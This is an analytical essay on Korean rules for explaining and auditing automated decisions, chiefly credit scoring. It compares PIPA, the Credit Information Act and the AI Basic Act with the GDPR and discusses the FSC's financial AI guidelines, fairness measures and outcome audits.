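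The same question has come up under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions. In *AI 可解釋性的法學意義及其實踐*, Huang Sieh-chuen of National Taiwan University argues that this information includes the most important factors, but not their weights or the source code. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that a company could instead tell people how far the result would have changed with different data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

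Computing time is another obstacle. Three inputs can be ordered in six ways, but 20 can be ordered in more than two quintillion, so software has to approximate Shapley values. A team led by KAIST's Choi Jae-sik worked with KakaoBank on a faster way to explain a financial model's judgments. AlphaGalileo's *KAIST-KakaoBank Speeds Up 'Explainable AI' by 11 Times* reports an average speedup of 8.5 times. This makes it more practical to produce an explanation for every customer but does not settle which explanation the customer should get.

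### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model did. The explanation in the example is faithful because the model did deduct 70 points for late payments. To justify the refusal, the bank would also have to show that the payment record is correct, that late payments predict default, and that it was entitled to count them so heavily.

An individual explanation is a weak tool for finding indirect discrimination. The short-history penalty, for example, is likely to fall hardest on young people and recent immigrants, who have had less time to borrow in Korea. The figure of −30 is faithful, but it does not show how often the penalty excludes people in those groups or whether they go on to repay. Finding that out requires data on many applicants.

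An explanation can also sound reasonable and be wrong about the model. Choi Hyung-kyu, in *설명가능한 인공지능(Explainable AI; XAI) 연구 동향과 시사점*, distinguishes interpretability, roughly how easily people can follow an explanation, from completeness, roughly how accurately it describes the system. Developers sometimes explain a complex model with a simpler one that imitates it. If the imitation is poor near the threshold, an applicant may get a clear reason that had little to do with the refusal. Someone with access to the original model can check the reason by changing the payment record and running the model again, but the applicant cannot.

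### The 2024 critique

Kim and Park argue that Article 37-2 protects people less well than Article 22 of the GDPR does. They object to the form and scope of Article 37-2 and to the content of the explanation.

Article 22 is also worded as a right, but European data protection authorities read it as a general ban on fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice adopted that reading in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are based on consent, necessary for a contract or authorised by law. PIPA allows automated decisions unless someone objects. Kim and Park accept that PIPA's wording creates a right, but think a ban may be better because people cannot refuse a decision they do not know about. They cite a government survey in which 62.2% of the public did not read privacy notices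 in detail.

The best reply is that a ban would change little for an ordinary borrower. Its exceptions for consent and contract are much like those in PIPA, and people who do not read notices would still agree to them. PIPA also expressly grants a right to an explanation, which people keep even when consent or a contract removes their right to refuse. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, although the Dun & Bradstreet ruling has since narrowed this difference.

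However, this reply is incomplete. When the GDPR allows an automated decision because of consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention. In the same situation under PIPA, the person can demand only an explanation and a review, and the decree does not state that a human must carry out the review. Amending the decree to require a human reviewer would meet much of the objection without a ban.

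The objection about scope concerns decisions made in several stages. Kim and Park cite a study in which 62% of Korean companies with at least 1,000 employees used AI in recruitment, and 20% relied on it alone to screen documents. Suppose software rejects most applicants in the first round and managers interview the rest. The GDPR applies to a decision based solely on automated processing, whereas PIPA refers to a completely automated *system*. A company could argue that its recruitment system includes managers and so is not completely automated.

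The regulator looks at the individual decision instead, and treats a rejection after an AI-only interview as fully automated. Kim and Park support that outcome but doubt that PIPA's wording allows it. Their reading seems too strict. PIPA does not define the system as the whole recruitment process, and for an applicant rejected in the first round, the software was the entire process. But the courts could disagree with the regulator, so an amendment would be safer.

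A related problem, which is harder to resolve through interpretation, is that PIPA requires an effect on a "right or duty", while the GDPR also covers similarly significant effects. A job applicant usually has no right to the job, so a company could argue that rejecting the applicant had serious practical consequences but no legal ones.

Kim and Park say the decree does not make clear what an explanation is for, or how a company should identify the "major" information in a model with billions of parameters. They propose that an explanation should give people enough information to object to or contest the decision. This is a sensible test, and it is a reason to add a counterfactual to the decree's list. They do not ask for detailed rules in every field, partly because few people use such rights. Between 2018 and mid-2022, Koreans made 36,224 requests for explanations to credit bureaus, compared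 with about 3.8 million individual score inquiries. The comparison probably understates demand among people with a grievance, since most people who look up their score have nothing to dispute.

### A human who only signs

Suppose the bank now has a loan officer approve each refusal. The officer has 400 to get through in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds each, and sees only the score and a button. The regulator considers a decision fully automated if the human approval is only a formality, so the applicant keeps the rights in Article 37-2.

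An officer who opens every file but nearly always agrees with the model is harder to judge. A low rate of reversals is poor evidence of rubber-stamping, because an officer has few reasons to disagree with a good model. Better evidence would be whether the officer sees the underlying records, has the power to overrule the score, and catches obvious errors.

The applicant has no access to any of this, and according to Kim and Park, the person refusing a decision has the burden of proof. The decree requires a description of the procedure, which would help because it should reveal what the officer did. But a bank that denies the decision was automated will also deny that it has to provide the description.

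Shin & Kim advised companies that the duties do not apply if an authorised person uses the system's output as reference material and really makes the decision. This gives companies a good reason to employ reviewers with real power. But it also means that applicants lose their right to an explanation when a conscientious officer makes the decision, even if the score heavily influenced the result. The EU's court avoided part of this problem in the SCHUFA case by treating the score itself as the automated decision where the lender relies heavily on it.

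### Explanations under other statutes

When a company evaluates someone's credit by computer without involving its employees, Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act takes precedence over Article 37-2, according to Baker McKenzie. The Assembly added Article 36-2 in 2020, three years before Article 37-2. The AI Basic Act's duty to plan for explanations can also apply to a loan decided this way.

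| | PIPA, Article 37-2 | Credit Information Act, Article 36-2 | AI Basic Act, Article 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Fully automated decisions about people | Fully automated credit evaluation | High-impact AI |
| Explanation covers | Result, major information, criteria, procedure | Result, major criteria, outline of the underlying information | Result, main criteria, outline of the training data |
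| What the person can do | Ask for an explanation or review; sometimes refuse | Ask for an explanation, submit favourable information, ask for correction or a new calculation | No request procedure in the article |

Under the Credit Information Act, the applicant can ask why the score is 520, show that the late payments are an error, and ask the bank to calculate the score again. With 590 points, the applicant should get the loan. These rights may be worth more than a right to refuse the automated decision, which would only have sent the same faulty record to a loan officer. Credit bureau customers commonly ask why their rating fell and how to raise it, and the second question is a request for a counterfactual.

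The AI Basic Act works differently because Article 34 only requires the business to have a plan. Article 3 adds the principle that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation, but it sets no deadline or procedure for obtaining one. Another provision is closer to justification than to explanation. According to Chambers, businesses that offer products or services using high-impact AI should try to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

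A loan applicant has no claim to an explanation under Article 37-2 or Article 36-2 if a loan officer made the decision, even if the officer gave real weight to a model's score. The bank may still need an explanation plan under the AI Basic Act, because that Act's definition of high-impact AI does not require full automation. But the applicant would be relying on the bank to follow the plan.

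## Auditing algorithms and the financial fairness guideline

Explanations of individual decisions seldom reveal whether a model disadvantages a whole group. Finding that out requires an algorithm audit, a structured examination of an algorithm's design, data or results against a stated standard. Korean lenders have had an outline of such a standard since 2021, issued by the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the country's financial regulator.

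### The 2021 guideline and Kim's part in it

Kim's OECD profile, *Byoungpil Kim*, gives the title of the document he helped to draft as "Guideline on AI Fairness for Financial Institutions". The best match is *금융분야 AI 운영 가이드라인* ("Guideline on Operating AI in the Financial Sector"), which the FSC announced on 8 July 2021. It covers much more than fairness.

The match is an inference, and Kim's role is uncertain. In a briefing of the same date, *금융분야 AI 가이드라인 및 주요 검토 필요사항*, the FSC credits the first draft to a research contract with "Ko Hak-soo (Seoul National University) and six others" but does not name the six. Kim and Ko wrote the 2022 data protection book together, so Kim may well have been one of them. The team's recommendations already included assessing fairness and non-discrimination, according to Park Sun-mi's *Creating an AI-Friendly Environment by Financial Authorities* (2021).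 Six industry associations then commented and the FSC revised the text, so there is no basis for attributing any particular sentence to Kim.

The FSC chose what it called "weak regulation". The guideline is a code of best practice, and the FSC rejected both legislation and formal administrative guidance, though it planned to consider a statute once AI was in wide use. The FSC (2021) announced in English that financial institutions "should follow" the guideline. But the text lets each company adjust how far the guideline applies and judge for itself whether its AI could seriously harm people's rights.

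A lender that follows the guideline first adopts ethical principles, assigns responsibilities and writes a risk policy. It then considers what harm the planned system could do, checks the training data for quality and bias, and tests the model's performance, fairness and explainability. After launch, it monitors the system and tells customers that it uses AI and how they can object. A designated senior person must approve any high-risk service, and outside contractors have to meet the same standards.

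The fairness clause leaves the choice of measure and target to the lender, which must consider the system's purpose, the effect on customers and the conflicts between measures. If the lender finds an imbalance, it must try to correct it. The briefing gives two examples:

- demographic parity, where equal results matter, as in improving access for people whom lenders have tended to exclude;
- equal true positive rates, for credit scoring, loan screening and insurance screening.

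Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, but the FSC's suggested test for lending covers only the latter. Two years later, Kim recommended a different measure in his thesis for models of this kind, equal predictive values. The bank in the earlier loan example approved 80% of good borrowers in both groups, so it would pass the FSC's test but fail Kim's. Kim may have changed his mind, lost the argument, or never worked on that passage.

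### The handbook and the 2026 revision

In August 2022 the FSC and nine other bodies published a more detailed handbook, *금융분야 AI 개발·활용 안내서*, with yes-or-no checklists for five services. Banks would apply the checklist for credit scoring and loans to themselves. Their own federation coordinated the writing of it, and major financial companies took part.

For fairness, the bank has to pick attributes that could lead to discrimination, such as sex, age, education and religion, and check whether results differ unreasonably by attribute. The checklist does not prescribe any of the three measures. In its example of good practice, a bank considers revising its model if these attributes make a difference of three or more internal grades between otherwise similar applicants.

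That test is loose, because a difference of two grades could easily decide whether someone gets a loan. Like any comparison of similar applicants, it also misses proxies such as postcode.

The FSC (2026) announced a revised guideline on 18 June 2026, which has been in force since 22 June. It has seven principles: governance, legitimacy, AI as a means of assistance, credibility, financial stability, good faith and security. Fairness is not among them, although a lender could reasonably read it into legitimacy (compliance with the law) or good faith towards consumers. Companies still decide how far to apply the guideline. Shin & Kim's *세종 Financial Regulation Review* (2026) advises them to check separately whether the AI Basic Act applies, because the Act's duties are binding.

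When a bank follows the principle that AI should only assist, an awkward side effect is that its loan decisions fall outside the rights to an explanation, which cover only fully automated decisions.

### What an audit examines

Audits differ mainly in what the auditor gets to see.

| Object of the audit | Access needed | What the auditor can find | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Policies, test reports, approvals | Steps the lender skipped | Reports that are wrong |
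| Data | Training records and protected attributes | Missing groups, biased records | How the model uses the data |
| Code or model | Source code, or permission to run the model on chosen inputs | Proxies and programming errors | Effects on real applicants |
| Outcomes | Decisions, group membership, later repayments | Gaps between groups | The reason for a gap |

The lender's own staff have the easiest access but the least independence. One bank in the handbook reduces this problem by having separate departments build and check its models, and by reporting the results to its board.

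An outside body that promises confidentiality can see almost as much. The FSC (2023) created such a system for credit bureaus, the companies that calculate credit scores. A committee checks how a bureau manages its data, whether it chose its algorithm and variables reasonably, whether the model is statistically significant, and whether the bureau can explain it to consumers. The FSC's announcement does not mention comparing results between groups, so a bureau might pass with a model that rates one group unfairly.

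The Financial Security Institute is preparing a broader evaluation. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Develops Financial AI Safety Evaluation System* (2026), the evaluation has ten criteria, including bias, and will formally start in 2027 after a pilot.

Researchers and journalists can sometimes audit a company without its cooperation by sending it pairs of applications that differ in one attribute. This works better for job applications than for loans, because a lender will look up the applicant's credit record and an invented person does not have one.

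### An outcome audit of a lender

Suppose an auditor examines the bank from the earlier example after it has received 10,000 applications from each group. The auditor first chooses which decisions to include (say, all first applications in one year) and which groups to compare. The discrimination statutes provide a starting list of groups, but the auditor should also check combinations of them, because a model can treat women and older people well on average and still treat older women badly.

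Next, the auditor should choose the fairness measure and the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results. Otherwise the bank can choose whichever test it passes. This bank fails both the four-fifths rule and predictive parity on the earlier figures.

The FSC's suggested measure for loans, the true positive rate, is the hardest to check. To calculate it, the auditor has to know how many good borrowers the bank refused, but the bank has no repayment records for applicants it refused. Some will have borrowed elsewhere, but because another lender approved them, they are not typical of the whole refused group.

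A more reliable method is to lend to a random sample of the people the model refused. If the bank did this for 200 people in each group, about 55 in A and 29 in B would repay. The bank refused 4,400 people in A and 5,600 in B, so at those rates it missed about 1,210 good borrowers in A and 812 in B. The true positive rate is then about 80% in both groups, and the bank passes.

But the rate in B could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 86%, so the trial could miss a gap of several points. It would also be expensive, because about 316 of the 400 borrowers would default.

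Kim's preferred measure is partly easier to use, because the bank's records show how many approved borrowers repaid. However, he also favours equal *negative* predictive values, meaning that refusals should be correct equally often in each group. Checking that requires the same missing information about whether refused applicants would have repaid.

If there is a gap, the auditor looks for its cause by retraining the model without one input at a time. An input that contributes much to the gap but little to the accuracy is the first candidate for removal. If no single input stands out, the bank can try a correction during training, such as the limits that Choi and colleagues tested. The bank must then repeat the audit on new applicants, because a correction that worked on old data may not keep working.

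None of this helps people already refused under the old model. The bank could score them again and invite those who now qualify to reapply. The handbook's fairness checklist does not include this step. Jang has called for stronger remedies for people harmed by AI credit scoring.

### Testing with sensitive information

In the handbook's examples, banks keep sex, age, religion and race out of the training data but check results by sex, age and religion. To compare approval rates by religion, for example, a bank must know its applicants' religions, even though the model must not use them.

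The difficulty varies by attribute. Banks already know their customers' sex and age, which PIPA does not class as sensitive information, but they still need a lawful purpose to use them in an audit. Religious belief, health (which often covers disability) and ethnicity are sensitive, so a bank generally needs separate consent or a specific legal basis to process them.

For sensitive information, the guideline requires consent or safeguards such as de-identification, an assessment of whether the bank needs the information, and protection against leaks and re-identification. If the bank relies on consent, the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and applicants who fear discrimination have the most reason to refuse. If it guesses ethnicity from surnames instead, it will make mistakes and create sensitive records about people who never disclosed their ethnicity.

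The most practical solution is to separate the attributes from the lending system. A unit outside the lending department, or an external auditor, would store them under coded identifiers, match them to decisions and give the bank only group totals. Totals for very small groups need care, because a total for three people can reveal something about each of them.

PIPA lets organisations use pseudonymised information without consent for statistics and scientific research, but it is debatable whether a bank's check of its own model qualifies. An explicit exception for discrimination testing, with a ban on using the data for anything else, would be clearer. The EU's AI Act already has such an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems.

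### Publishing how a system works

In his 2021 column, Kim feared that publishing how recommendation systems work would invite manipulation, as it had with Google's early ranking by links. He thought people might manipulate the systems for fame, influence over public opinion or advertising revenue. He also took concerns about the systems' side effects seriously, including the complaint that they deepen social division.

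Sangchul Park, his thesis supervisor, makes a similar argument about models that classify people. If a lender must disclose its model's parameters, applicants will adjust whatever they can change. Those features then become less informative, and the prediction depends more on features that nobody can change, such as race and gender. Disclosure can also help attackers copy or deceive the model.

The case for public scrutiny is strongest where people cannot easily avoid a system. In 2020 Jinbonet, a digital rights group, requested records from Korean public institutions that used AI interviews in hiring, and went to court when it did not get them. Job applicants have good reason to ask whether anyone tested the software for bias before it scored their interviews, and an institution can answer without revealing which words or expressions earn points.

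Confidential audits could address much of Kim's concern, although he does not propose them in the column. An auditor would see the model, while the public would see the groups, the measure, the results and the auditor's name. Knowing that a bank approves women at 0.9 times the rate of men would not help anyone improve a loan application. For credit scoring and hiring, Park would also disclose how much immutable features affect the result. This is fairly safe because applicants cannot change those features to game the system.

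The public would still have to trust the auditor, who may depend on the company for future work. A regulator could reduce that risk by choosing the auditor itself or repeating some of the tests. Confidential audits would also help less with the recommendation systems Kim was writing about than with lending, because an auditor can count refused loans by group but has no agreed measure of how far a video service has narrowed someone's views.

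### Sector guidance and a general law

Park's paper makes the main argument for separate rules. He reports that of 124 sets of AI principles issued up to July 2022, 108 had provisions on fairness and 96 on transparency. He accepts that such principles may have done some good while they were voluntary, but he objects to turning them into uniform law. A surgical robot mainly threatens people's safety, whereas a credit score mainly threatens the fair distribution of loans. He would adapt existing law to four types of AI until there is better evidence about the harms of each.

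The AI Basic Act is partly open to this objection, because Article 34 sets much the same duties for high-impact systems in very different fields. But the Act is less strict than the EU draft that Park criticised, which originally required training data to be "free of errors". Korean businesses also have considerable freedom to decide what goes into their risk management plans.

Article 35, on assessing the effect on fundamental rights, is weaker still, because a business need only *try* to carry out an assessment. Public bodies must give preference to products that have been assessed, which is a real incentive for a company selling recruitment software to the state but matters much less to a bank lending to the public.

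The best argument for a general law is that sector guidance is voluntary and uneven. Employers have no equivalent of the FSC to write a detailed handbook for hiring models, and in finance the revised guideline no longer has a principle devoted to fairness. Sector guidance is also not always more concrete than a general law. In The Asia Business Daily's *Capital Research Institute*, a researcher named Noh complains that abstract principles take companies a long time to interpret, become outdated quickly, and overlap with existing financial rules and the basic law.

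Park is right that the measure should depend on what the AI does, but the duty to test need not depend on that. The Assembly could require every business whose high-impact AI makes decisions about people to compare groups, keep the results and show them to a regulator on request. For loans, the FSC could then set the measure and the largest acceptable gap, both of which it left to each lender in 2021.
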